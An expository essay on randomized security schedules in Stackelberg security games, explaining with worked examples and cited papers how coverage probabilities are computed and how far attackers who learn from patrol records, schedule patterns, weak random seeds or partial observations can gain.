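# Randomized security schedules against attackers who learn patterns from data

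## How randomized security schedules are computed and what they promise

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender spreads limited guards over targets and an attacker picks a target to attack. Security agencies use these models to compute a set of probabilities, then draw their actual patrols at random according to those probabilities. They randomize because an attacker can watch the patrols beforehand and learn a fixed timetable. According to *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), police at Los Angeles International Airport began to randomize their road checkpoints this way in 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service began to randomize its flight assignments in 2009. The US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers have also used versions of the method.

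The model has always allowed for an attacker who learns. The early papers mention only surveillance, but an attacker can now use machine learning to search a long record of patrols for regularities that a human watcher would miss. Here, a learning attacker is anyone who estimates the defender's behavior from observations, by statistics or machine learning. Whether randomization still protects against such an attacker depends on what the mathematics guarantees. Stating that guarantee requires a little game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides.

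### Targets, guards and payoffs

The targets might be airport terminals, flights or stretches of a park. Each target has four numbers, called payoffs, for what the defender and the attacker each get if the attack meets a guard and if it does not. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Jain, Pita and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which an attack on a covered target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an uncovered one gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter.

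The model assumes that covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It also assumes that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard covers it, not on where other guards are. This second assumption makes large problems solvable because it lets one number per target represent the whole patrol plan.

With two guards and four targets, there are six complete assignments, one for each pair of targets. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete assignments. Each day the defender uses one assignment, called the draw, picked at random from this distribution. A target's coverage probability is the chance that a guard covers it under the mixed strategy, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that include it. If a target has coverage probability c, the defender's average payoff from an attack on it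 is c times the covered payoff plus (1 − c) times the uncovered payoff. With the illustrative numbers above and c = 0.6, the defender averages −5 and the attacker 6.

With 100 targets and 10 guards there are about 17 trillion assignments, far too many to list. Jain and colleagues showed that the defender can instead work with 100 coverage probabilities, one per target. If the guards are interchangeable and each can stand at any one target, every list of probabilities that adds up to no more than the number of guards corresponds to some mixed strategy. Scheduling constraints can break this correspondence. Suppose a single air marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. No schedule can then cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without covering flight 2, because both tours include it.

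### Why the defender commits to the probabilities

The hard part of randomizing a security schedule is choosing the probabilities. In the standard model, the defender moves first and commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker then learns the probabilities exactly, though not the day's draw, and plays a best response, which is the attack with the highest expected payoff given the attacker's beliefs about coverage. Games with this leader-and-follower structure are called Stackelberg games, and economists first used them to study competition between two firms. The defender's best mixed strategy against an attacker who learns it and best-responds is the Stackelberg equilibrium, and the defender's expected payoff there is the Stackelberg value.

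A defender can reveal the probabilities behind a schedule without necessarily helping the attacker. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who announces "rock" loses, but a player who announces that they will choose each move at random with probability one third gives away nothing useful. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved a general result of this kind. A player who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, where both sides move at once and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

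Committing first sometimes gives a player a much higher payoff than moving simultaneously. In a small game from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), the leader earns 1 when both sides move simultaneously and 2.5 by committing to an even coin toss between two moves. The coin toss leaves the follower indifferent between two replies, and the model assumes that an indifferent follower picks the reply the leader prefers. The leader can usually get nearly the same payoff without this assumption by shifting the odds slightly, which makes the preferred reply strictly better for the follower.

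The convention has no effect in a zero-sum game, where whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, because two attacks with the same payoff for the attacker also cause the defender the same loss. A game that is not zero-sum is called a general-sum game.

### Four targets and two guards

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives a zero-sum example small enough to solve by hand. The defender has two guards, each of whom can cover any one of four targets.

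| Target | Defender's payoff if covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered | Optimal coverage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 |

The attacker's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed, so an uncovered target 1 or 2 is worth 2 to the attacker and an uncovered target 3 or 4 is worth 1.

Any fixed assignment does badly against an attacker who knows it. If the guards always stand at targets 1 and 2, the attacker hits target 3 and the defender gets −1. Every other fixed pair leaves target 1 or 2 open, and the defender gets −2. Covering every target with probability one half is better. The defender then averages −1/2 if the attacker hits target 1 or 2 and +1/2 if the attacker hits target 3 or 4, so a well-informed attacker chooses target 1 or 2. This even spread wastes guards on targets 3 and 4, which the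 attacker already avoids.

The defender does best by shifting coverage from the safer pair to the more exposed pair until the attacker has no reason to prefer any target. If a target is covered with probability x, an attack on it gives the defender an expected payoff of x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2 for targets 1 and 2, and 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 for targets 3 and 4. To guarantee a payoff of at least u, the defender must cover targets 1 and 2 with probability at least (u + 2)/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability at least (u + 1)/3 each, for a total of (4u + 6)/3. Two guards supply a total coverage of 2, so u can be at most 0. At u = 0 the required coverage is exactly (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and an attack on any target gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.

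No schedule can guarantee the defender more than the coverage above does. Suppose the attacker ignores the guards and picks one of the four targets with equal probability. With no guards, the defender's payoffs at the four targets add up to −6. Each guard raises the payoff at one target by 3, so two guards bring the total to 0 wherever they stand. The defender averages 0 against this attacker, so no schedule can guarantee more than 0, which the coverage above already secures. The matching bounds are an instance of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) notes that, as a consequence, the optimal Stackelberg strategy in a zero-sum game is also a Nash strategy. The defender in such a game doesn't need to know whether the attacker has been watching, because the same schedule is optimal either way.

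Jain and colleagues turned the idea of making the attacker indifferent into a fast procedure. It starts with the targets most attractive to the attacker, here 1 and 2, each worth 2 if unguarded. It raises their coverage until they are worth only 1, the same as targets 3 and 4. This takes 1/3 coverage each, or two thirds of one guard. It then spreads the remaining four thirds evenly over all four targets, which adds another 1/3 to each and lowers the attacker's expected payoff from 1 to 0 at every target. In other games the targets get unequal additions, because a guard's presence changes the attacker's payoff more at some targets than at others, and some unattractive targets may get no coverage.

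The same coverage probabilities can be turned into patrols in more than one way. The defender could cover targets 1 and 2 together with probability 2/3 and targets 3 and 4 together with probability 1/3. Xu and colleagues also give a version that uses all six pairs: targets 1 and 2 with probability 10/27, targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/27, and each of the four mixed pairs with probability 4/27. Both versions produce the same coverage and the same value of 0 against an attacker who knows only the probabilities. They are no longer equivalent under information leakage, when the attacker sees part of the day's draw before choosing a target.

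### The guarantee

In a zero-sum security game, a defender who draws each day's assignment from the Stackelberg mixed strategy gets, on average, at least the Stackelberg value against any attacker whose choice is independent of that day's draw. This holds whether the attacker knows the probabilities exactly, has a rough estimate of them, or knows nothing about them, because the Stackelberg value is what the defender gets when the attacker picks the target that is worst for the defender. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, by Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, states this for an attacker who estimates the probabilities from a limited number of observed days.

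The schedule guarantees a minimum average payoff, so a value of 0 in the four-target example does not mean that attacks do no harm. An attack on target 1 meets a guard two times in three, and the defender loses 2 the rest of the time. The guaranteed value depends on the number of guards. The same calculation gives −3/4 for one guard, 0 for two and +3/4 for three. The guarantee also depends on the payoffs being accurate. If the defender lost 4 instead of 1 from an uncovered attack on target 3, the schedule computed above would yield an average of −2 there.

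The zero-sum condition also matters, because without it an attacker with slightly wrong beliefs can do the defender more damage than one with perfect knowledge. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with three targets and one guard in which the attacker gets 1 for attacking an uncovered target and 0 for a covered one. The defender gets 0 if the attacked target is uncovered, but gains 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack at target 1, 2 or 3. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, each target is covered with probability 1/3. The attacker is then indifferent among the targets and, by the convention on ties, attacks target 3, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 1. If the attacker slightly misjudges the coverage and attacks target 1 instead, the defender's expected payoff drops to 1/3. The defender could instead cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees an expected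 payoff of 6/11 whatever the attacker does but gives up the possibility of an expected payoff of 1.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether deployed systems solve zero-sum games, and published accounts differ. Korzhyk and colleagues, whose main examples are the Los Angeles airport and the air marshals, write that security games in deployed applications are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, which need not matter much to the defender. Blum and colleagues call the zero-sum assumption mild and point out that many deployed systems use it, including the Coast Guard's. Both accounts can be right because they name different systems. Outsiders have trouble checking because, as Krever and colleagues note, researchers largely lack access to the target values that agencies use in these models.

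### What an attacker could learn

An attacker with a long record of past patrols could try to learn the probabilities behind the schedule. The simplest way is to count how often guards appear at each target, but a machine-learning model might learn the probabilities from fewer or messier observations. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can at most learn the mixed strategy exactly, and the Stackelberg model already assumes the attacker knows it. Better estimates bring the attacker closer to a best response that the defender has already planned for. In the four-target example, they don't help the attacker at all, because all four targets give the same expected payoff.

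Patterns within the schedule can help an attacker because they can reveal something about today's draw. Suppose the defender in the example covers targets 1 and 2 for two days, targets 3 and 4 on the third, and then repeats the cycle. Each target has a guard as often as the optimal probabilities require, but an attacker who has noticed the cycle will never meet one, because the choice of target is no longer independent of the draw. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a supervisor avoids sending a team to the same place two days in a row, or when seeing a guard at one target changes the chance of a guard at another. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two extremes for sensors on a network, an attacker who sees the actual configuration and one who sees only the distribution it comes from. In the zero-sum case,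 the defender never does better against the first attacker than against the second.

The attacker could also learn how the defender reacts to past attacks. A defender who draws from the same mixed strategy every day, regardless of past attacks, gives the attacker no reactions to learn. But many defenders do not know the attacker's payoffs, and some estimate them from earlier attacks and then recompute the schedule. An attacker who understands this process can attack an unrewarding target today to shift the guards tomorrow. The attacker's choice may still be independent of each day's draw, so protection on any single day depends on whether the recomputed schedule is still optimal for the true payoffs.

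## Theory: what an attacker gains by learning the probabilities

The guarantee for zero-sum games takes a few lines to prove. It does not establish how much a defender could gain by exploiting an attacker's ignorance, or how a defender in a general-sum game should prepare for an attacker's small errors.

### Why a better estimate cannot beat a zero-sum schedule

If the defender uses the Stackelberg mixed strategy, each target has a fixed expected payoff for the attacker. Let A be the highest of these payoffs. An attacker who knows the probabilities exactly attacks a target with expected payoff A. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender's expected payoff is −A, which is the Stackelberg value.

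An attacker who has only an estimate of the probabilities still attacks some target, and the payoff there is at most A, the highest available. The defender therefore gets at least −A. This holds for every estimate the attacker might have formed, so it also holds on average over them. Blum and colleagues use this argument as their first lemma.

The argument holds however the attacker formed the estimate, as long as the choice of target is independent of the day's draw. Learning still helps the attacker avoid bad targets. An optimal schedule may leave unattractive targets with little coverage, and an uninformed attacker may waste an attack on one of them. When the attacker learns to avoid them, the defender loses the benefit of such mistakes, which the Stackelberg value never included.

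### Planning for an attacker who has watched for only a few days

If attackers usually know less than the model assumes, a defender might try to exploit their ignorance. Blum and colleagues modeled an attacker who watches for k days and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. They worked out how much a defender loses by using the standard schedule, computed for a fully informed attacker, instead of the best possible schedule against an attacker with exactly k observations.

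Let payoffs run from −1 to 1, and let there be m guards who can each cover up to d targets at once. The tailored schedule then beats the standard one by at most

2√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1),

which the paper shortens to O(√(ln(mdk)/k)), meaning that the advantage grows no faster than a constant times that expression.

The bound does not depend on the total number of targets, because the attack always falls on one of the mdk + 1 targets with the highest payoff to the attacker when unguarded. In k days the attacker sees guards at no more than mdk different targets, so at least one target in this group was unguarded on every observed day. To this attacker, that target looks at least as good as any target outside the group.

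The rest of the proof limits how far the observed frequencies can stray from the true coverage. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sampling error, shows that with high probability no target in the group has a true coverage more than √(ln(mdk + 1)/k) above its observed coverage. The observed frequencies are a mixed strategy that the defender could have used, and the attacker best-responds to them, so the defender would earn at most the Stackelberg value if they were accurate. A gap of e between true and observed coverage changes the defender's payoff by at most 2e, which gives the first term of the bound. The second term accounts for the small chance of a larger error.

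Blum and colleagues also constructed a game in which the tailored schedule does better than the standard one, to show that the bound has nearly the right form. Half the targets are valuable and half are almost worthless. The standard schedule guards each half with probability 1/2, and the defender's average payoff is 0. The tailored schedule shifts a little coverage towards the valuable half. About 16% of the time, the attacker wrongly concludes by chance that the valuable half is less guarded, and attacks where the coverage is higher. The defender's gain is close to 0.159/√(k + 1). The table gives both figures for ten guards who each cover one target.

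| Days observed (k) | Most the tailored schedule can gain | Gain in the constructed game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.04 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 365 | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Payoffs span a range of 2, so the bound is weak when the attacker has watched for only 20 days. After a year of daily observation, it limits the gain to 0.30, or 15% of the range. Multiplying guard capacity by 20 raises the one-year bound only to 0.35, because m and d enter through a logarithm. The two columns differ by a factor of 30 or more. Both shrink roughly as 1/√k, but the theory does not determine how large the gain is in a typical game.

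The advantage can also stay near 1/2 when there are many guards and few observations. Suppose there are 300 targets and three guards, and the defender's payoff is 1 for stopping an attack and 0 otherwise. The standard schedule covers each target one day in a hundred and earns 0.01. If the attacker watches for only two days, the defender can label six of the targets AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, pick one of the four letters at random each day, and guard the three targets whose labels contain it. Each of the six then has a guard half the time. In two days the attacker sees guards for at most two letters, say A and B, so CD looks unguarded. The attacker goes there and meets a guard with probability 1/2.

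This works only if the attacker prefers those six targets to the other 294, which also look unguarded. Blum and colleagues ensure this with a rule that sends the attacker to the lowest-numbered of equally attractive targets. Their construction also needs guard capacity that grows rapidly with k. The guards must cover a total of 126 targets a day for five observations and more than 92,000 for ten, which makes the construction impractical against a patient attacker.

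In 2012, two years before that analysis, An, Kempe and colleagues argued in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* for tailoring the schedule to the attacker's limited observations. In their model, the attacker starts with a prior belief about the schedule, updates it by Bayes' rule after a fixed number of observations, and attacks the target that then looks best. They assume the defender knows both the prior belief and the number of observations.

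One example has two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, and a single guard. If the attacker watches for one day, the defender's best payoff is −0.497. A second day of watching raises it to about −0.47. Over two days, the attacker often sees the guard once at each target, believes the coverage is equal, and attacks the slightly more valuable target 1. The defender therefore benefits from guarding target 1 about 61% of the time.

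The tailored schedule in this example depends on the attacker not knowing the probabilities. The standard schedule guarantees the defender at least −0.497 against any attacker. The tailored schedule puts 61% of the coverage on target 1, so an attacker who knows the probabilities hits target 2 and the defender gets −0.60. An and colleagues warn that such a schedule could backfire seriously if the estimate of the attacker's observations is slightly off.

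They also ran simulations on 100 random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. The standard schedule earned 49.3 points less than one tailored to the number of observations when the attacker made one observation, and 26.2 less when the attacker made ten. Planning for one observation lost 41.0 points when the attacker made ten, while planning for ten lost 21.3 when the attacker made one, so it is safer to overestimate the number of observations. The results were similar on payoffs from the canine patrols at Los Angeles airport, with eight terminals and one dog team.

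These gains look much larger than the theorem of Blum and colleagues would suggest, for two reasons. The simulated games are not zero-sum, as Blum and colleagues point out, and the simulated attacker learns very slowly. It starts out believing that all five assignments are equally likely, as firmly as if it had 55 days of evidence. After ten real observations, it estimates a target's coverage at 32% if a guard stood there every day and at 17% if no guard ever did. A defender can exploit such slow learning, but has much less to exploit when an attacker fits a model to a long patrol record without a strong prior belief. An and colleagues found that their tailored schedule approaches the standard one as observations accumulate.

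### When the attacker's mistakes hurt the defender

The zero-sum proof relied on the attacker's loss being the defender's gain. In a general-sum game, an attacker's mistake may hurt both sides, as in the three-target game of Korzhyk and colleagues. Blum and colleagues give another example, with one guard and two targets that matter. The attacker gets 1 from an unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one. The defender gains 1 by stopping an attack on target 1, loses 1 if an attack on target 2 succeeds, and gets 0 otherwise. The defender would therefore much rather the attack came at target 1.

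The Stackelberg equilibrium guards each target half the time. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets and by convention attacks target 1, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 1/2. If the attacker instead watches for an odd number of days first, one target will by chance have been guarded more often, and the attacker will choose the other. Each target is equally likely to be attacked, and the defender expects 1/2 if it is target 1 and −1/2 if it is target 2, for an average of 0. This average does not improve if the attacker watches for longer, because the attacker is indifferent at the true probabilities and even a tiny sampling error decides the attack.

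The defender can fix this by guarding target 2 slightly more than target 1, so that target 1 is actually the better choice for the attacker. (Blum and colleagues print the shift in the opposite direction, apparently by mistake, since the attacker prefers the less guarded target.) If the attacker has enough observations, the shift can be tiny, and the defender gets nearly 1/2. The standard schedule can therefore fall short by close to 1/2 in a general-sum game.

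In this game, the defender does better when the attacker learns the probabilities accurately. Suppose the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.45 and target 2 with probability 0.55. An attacker who has watched for 11 days picks the wrong target about 37% of the time, and the defender's average payoff is 0.12. After 101 days, the attacker errs about 16% of the time and the defender's average rises to 0.31. After 1,001 days, the attacker almost never errs and the defender gets 0.45.

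Ties like this one are common because the usual way of computing a schedule creates them, and a defender normally breaks them by shifting the odds slightly. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can fail when patrol routes link targets. In one of its examples, a single patrol can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

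| Target | Attacker's payoff, unguarded / guarded | Defender's payoff, unguarded / guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 2 / −2 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | 3 / −3 | −2 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / −8 | −3 / 30 |

In the standard equilibrium, the defender runs each patrol half the time. The attacker then expects a payoff of 0 from targets 1, 2 and 3 and −2 from target 4. By convention, the attacker breaks the tie by picking target 2, and the defender expects a payoff of 50.

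No schedule can make target 2 the attacker's single best choice. If the first patrol runs with probability c, the attacker expects 1 − 2c from target 1, twice that from target 2 and three times that from target 3. These values are positive when c is below 1/2, which makes target 3 best, and negative when c is above 1/2, which makes target 1 best. If c is 1/2, an attacker whose estimate is slightly too high or too low attacks target 1 or target 3, and the defender gets about 0 instead of 50.

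Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some schedule makes it the attacker's only best choice. They propose planning with inducible targets alone, which gives an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. In the example, the defender then runs the first patrol with probability just over 9/14. This makes target 4 the attacker's best choice and earns the defender about 8.8, which is far less than 50 but which the defender can actually get. Finding such a schedule takes about as much computing time as finding a standard one.

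The problem disappears if guards can skip any target on a route and the schedule gives some coverage to the target the attacker is supposed to choose. Air marshals, for example, cannot skip a connecting flight. To see how often the problem arises, Guo and colleagues generated random games with at least three guards and 400 to 800 targets. Depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the standard equilibrium was higher than she could actually secure in 18% to 38% of games. In 4% to 26%, a different schedule would have secured more.

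The favorable convention is still in use. In *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) design their defense algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium of the standard kind. They changed the payoffs slightly and found that the defender's results changed in proportion. This is reassuring about small errors in the payoffs, but it does not test an attacker who is slightly wrong about the defense.

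### Building in a margin for error

An inducible equilibrium holds up against arbitrarily small errors, but an attacker working from a few months of data makes larger ones. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the attacker choose any target whose expected payoff is within δ of the best one. The defender assumes the attacker will pick whichever of these is worst for the defender, and chooses the best schedule under that assumption. The model applies whether the attacker has misjudged the coverage or the defender has misjudged the attacker's payoffs.

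How much the defender loses through this caution depends on how easily the defender can steer the attacker. Gan and colleagues measure this with the inducibility gap, Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every target, some schedule makes that target better for the attacker than every other by at least Δ. If payoffs are scaled between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the robust schedule earns the defender at least the Stackelberg value minus δ/Δ.

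In the proof, the defender mixes the standard schedule with a second one, given weight δ/Δ, under which the intended target leads by Δ. The intended target leads by at least δ in the mixture, so an attacker who errs by up to δ still chooses it. The defender keeps at least a 1 − δ/Δ share of the Stackelberg value.

In the two-target game, guarding target 1 with probability 0.45 gives it a lead of 0.1. This lowers the defender's payoff by 0.05 from the guaranteed 1/2, but protects against any attacker who errs by less than 0.1. In the four-target patrol game, Δ is 0 because target 2 can never take the lead, so the bound gives no protection. A drop like the one from 50 to 8.8 is then possible.

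An attacker with better data makes smaller errors, so the defender can plan with a smaller δ. If Δ is positive, the robust payoff approaches the full Stackelberg value as δ goes to 0. The defender's payoff therefore moves towards the Stackelberg value as the attacker learns, in both zero-sum and general-sum games. With an ignorant attacker, the payoff is at or above that value in a zero-sum game but may be below it in a general-sum game.

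The standard schedule is not a safe substitute for the robust one, and neither is the schedule that prepares for the worst possible choice of target, including choices no sensible attacker would make. Gan and colleagues constructed a game in which both fall short of the robust schedule by at least 1/4 on a scale of 0 to 1. But even approximating the robust schedule closely is NP-hard, which means that no method can do it efficiently in all cases unless P equals NP. The exact algorithm in the paper takes time that grows exponentially with the number of targets.

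### Attackers who have not watched at all

If the attacker does no surveillance, the two sides in effect move at once, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, this schedule can differ from the Stackelberg schedule, which is the best one against an attacker who has learned the probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues, whose article extends a 2010 conference paper by Yin and others, found that every Stackelberg schedule is also a Nash schedule in a broad class of games, those where guards can skip any target on their routes. In these games, a defender who cannot tell whether the attacker has been watching needs only one schedule.

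Their three-target game, in which stopping an attack is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender, shows why. The Stackelberg schedule guards each target one third of the time. Suppose an attacker who has not observed the schedule picks the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Guarding any target then earns the defender 6/11 on average, since 6/11 × 1, 3/11 × 2 and 2/11 × 3 are all equal. The defender therefore has no reason to change the schedule, and the attacker has no reason to change either, because every target is guarded equally often. The schedule is the same as against an informed attacker, but the defender earns 6/11 instead of the 1 earned in that case.

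A schedule that is optimal against both an attacker who knows the probabilities and one who knows nothing about them can be far from optimal against an attacker with partial knowledge. In the two-target game of Blum and colleagues, guarding each target half the time is optimal in both extreme cases. But against an attacker who has watched for 1,001 days, the defender's payoff from this schedule is nearly 1/2 lower than from one that guards one target slightly more often.

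### Attackers who keep learning while the schedule changes

So far the schedule has stayed fixed while the attacker studied it. In practice the defender may change it, and can then exploit an attacker who learns from the past.

In an invented game, one patrol chooses between a north route that covers target 1 and a south route that covers targets 2 and 3. At target 1, the attacker gains 1 if the target is unguarded and loses 1 if it is guarded. At target 2, the attacker gains 0.1 if it is unguarded and loses 1 if it is guarded. The attacker gains nothing at target 3 either way, but it is the only target the defender cares about. If the attacker strikes there, the defender gains 1 if the target is guarded and loses 1 if it is unguarded. If the patrol goes north less than half the time, the attacker prefers target 1 to target 3, so the patrol can cover target 3 at most half the time and still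 draw the attack there. The defender's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the defender runs the north route for 100 days and then the south route for 100 days. The attacker learns each evening where the patrol went, keeps a running total of the payoff each target would have given, and always attacks the target with the highest total. After the first 100 days the totals are −100, 10 and 0, and the attacker has been attacking target 2. Once the patrol goes south, target 2's total falls to 0 within ten days, while target 1's total climbs from −100 but does not reach 0 until the end. For about 90 days in between, the attacker attacks target 3 and meets the patrol there every time. The defender averages 0.45 a day in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

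This attacker learned well by the common standard of regret, which is the difference between what a learner earned and what the best single choice, repeated throughout, would have earned. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time. The attacker earned about 0 in total, and attacking any single target on all 200 days would have earned no more than 0, so there was no regret. Swap regret is a stricter measure, calculated separately for the days on which the learner made each choice. On the 90 days when the attacker chose target 3, attacking target 1 instead would have earned 90.

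Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that the difference between these measures matters in general. A player who plans ahead can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no option that is never better than some mix of the others. In some games, the planner can earn strictly more than the Stackelberg value against what Deng and colleagues call mean-based learners, which mostly pick whichever option has performed best so far. Standard algorithms such as multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

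The planner cannot beat the Stackelberg value if the learner has no swap regret, if the learner has only two options, or if their payoffs always add up to the same number. The last condition holds in every zero-sum security game, so a defender in one can't profit in the long run from misleading a no-regret attacker, because the defender loses as much setting up the deception as it later gains.

Calibration gives a more intuitive test of whether an attacker is naive. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) applies the idea to an attacker who forecasts the defender's mixed strategy each round and best-responds to the forecast. The attacker is calibrated if the average forecast is close to the defender's actual average strategy over all the rounds in which the forecast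 led to an attack on a given target. The definition requires this over every sufficiently long stretch of time, so that accurate forecasts in one period cannot offset inaccurate ones in another. The attacker needs to see only the draws, not the probabilities behind them.

Against such an attacker, no sequence of strategies can give the defender a long-run average payoff above the Stackelberg value. In the rounds where the attacker chose target 3, that target was a best response to each forecast, so it is also a best response to their average. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the defender's actual strategies in those rounds have nearly the same average. The defender therefore earns about what a fixed schedule would earn against an attacker who knew it, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other target. The attacker in the invented game fails the calibration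 test, because attacking target 3 makes sense only if the patrol goes north at least half the time, and on those 90 days it always went south.

Haghtalab and colleagues also proved that the defender can reach the Stackelberg value against a calibrated attacker, even without initially knowing the attacker's payoffs. Their algorithm tries out strategies, infers from the attacks which one is nearly optimal, and keeps playing it. As in the robust equilibria, the chosen strategy is some distance from any tie, so a small forecasting error doesn't change the target. Together, the two theorems show that the Stackelberg value is the best the defender can achieve against a calibrated attacker.

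The bound on the defender's shortfall shrinks slowly, roughly with the fourteenth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16,000 times as many rounds. Actual performance could be much better than the bound, but an agency that sees a few attacks a year could not rely on the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the attacker responds to each day's forecast without trying to influence what the defender learns.

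These results concern a single attacker. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample where a player facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value per round. That value assumes that the learners reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which no-regret learning does not ensure. The player can still guarantee the correlated Stackelberg value, which allows the learners' choices to depend on one another. The single-attacker theorems are therefore a weaker guide for a park or a coastline where many offenders learn at once.

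## Theory: what an attacker gains from patterns within the schedule

The zero-sum guarantee fails if a pattern in the schedule helps the attacker predict the day's draw, even when every coverage probability is right.

### A rule against repeats

Suppose one team guards one of two gates each day, and an attacker gains 1 at the unguarded gate and 0 at the guarded one. Choosing the gate by a fair coin toss each morning holds the attacker to an average of 1/2, and no schedule for one team can do better. Now suppose a supervisor forbids the team from standing at the same gate three days running. The rule breaks up streaks that look careless, and the team still spends half its days at each gate. But after two days at one gate the team must move to the other, so an attacker who has learned the rule can attack the gate it just left and be certain of gaining 1.

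The rule makes some days predictable. After two days at the same gate, the team has to switch, so anyone who has been watching knows where it will be. On all other days the coin decides. Half of the coin-toss days repeat the previous gate and so force a switch the next day, and a coin toss always follows a forced day. If f is the share of forced days, then f = (1 − f)/2, so f = 1/3. An attacker who strikes on an arbitrary day always succeeds if the day is forced and succeeds half the time otherwise, for an overall success rate of 2/3. An attacker who waits for a forced day always succeeds.

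An attacker can exploit this rule without machine learning. Attacking whichever gate the team guarded yesterday also succeeds 2/3 of the time, because the team switches on every forced day and on half of the others. The rule isn't hard to notice either. If a fair coin chose the gate each day, 30 days would pass without a run of three only about once in 400 tries, so a month of notes is strong evidence of the rule. A trained model would be more useful for finding patterns that nobody thinks to look for, such as a team that rarely drives to the far gate after a night shift.

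Weighting the coin differently does not help. Under the rule, the team either sometimes repeats a gate, which determines the next day's gate, or never repeats one, which determines the gate every day. The coverage probability of 1/2 is only an average over days, so an attacker who is willing to wait can choose a day when the team's gate is predictable.

### What independent and secret draws require

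To restore the guarantee, the defender has to draw each day's complete assignment from the mixed strategy, independently of earlier days, and use it unchanged. A supervisor who redraws whenever the result looks wrong is sampling from a different distribution. Crews need rest and vehicles need servicing, and the defender can respect these limits by drawing a whole week at once from the feasible weeks. But an attacker who watches on Monday then sees part of the draw, which may help them predict the rest of the week.

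The draw must also stay secret until the attacker has committed to a target. Drawing a month of assignments in advance does no harm if no outsider can see the list, but a printed roster or an insider can reveal it.

Secrecy also depends on how the computer produces random numbers. Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, a formula that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers. Anyone who knows the formula and the seed can compute every future draw. If the scheduling software takes its seed from the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds, and each day's observation at the two gates rules out about half of those that remain. Even though the draws would pass ordinary tests of randomness, after 20 days the right seed is usually the only one left. Even with an unpredictable seed, an attacker can work out the internal state of some general-purpose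 generators from a long enough run of their output. Cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this, but they still need a seed from an unpredictable source such as electronic noise.

### When the attacker sees part of today's draw

Choosing each day's schedule independently does not protect against an attacker who sees some of that day's guards before choosing a target. The four-target example, where the optimal coverage gives the defender an average payoff of 0, shows how much the defender can lose. Xu and colleagues let the attacker see whether target 1 has a guard that day.

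Suppose the defender uses the two fixed pairs, guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open, and attacking either gives the defender a payoff of −1. An attacker who sees no guard at target 1 attacks there, which gives the defender a payoff of −2. The defender's average payoff is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−2) = −4/3.

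The mixture of all six pairs does better with the same coverage. When target 1 has a guard, the second guard is at target 2 with probability 5/9 and at targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The defender then averages −1/3 whichever of these three targets the attacker strikes. The defender still loses 2 when target 1 is unguarded, so the overall average is −8/9. No other mixture with this coverage does better against this leak, because −1/3 is the highest average the defender can guarantee with one guard for the other three targets.

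The defender can do better still by changing the coverage. Since an attacker who sees target 1 open will always hit it, the best schedule never leaves it open. It pairs target 1 with target 2 five-ninths of the time and with targets 3 and 4 two-ninths of the time each, for an average payoff of −1/3. But this schedule also gives −1/3 when nothing leaks, while the original coverage gives 0.

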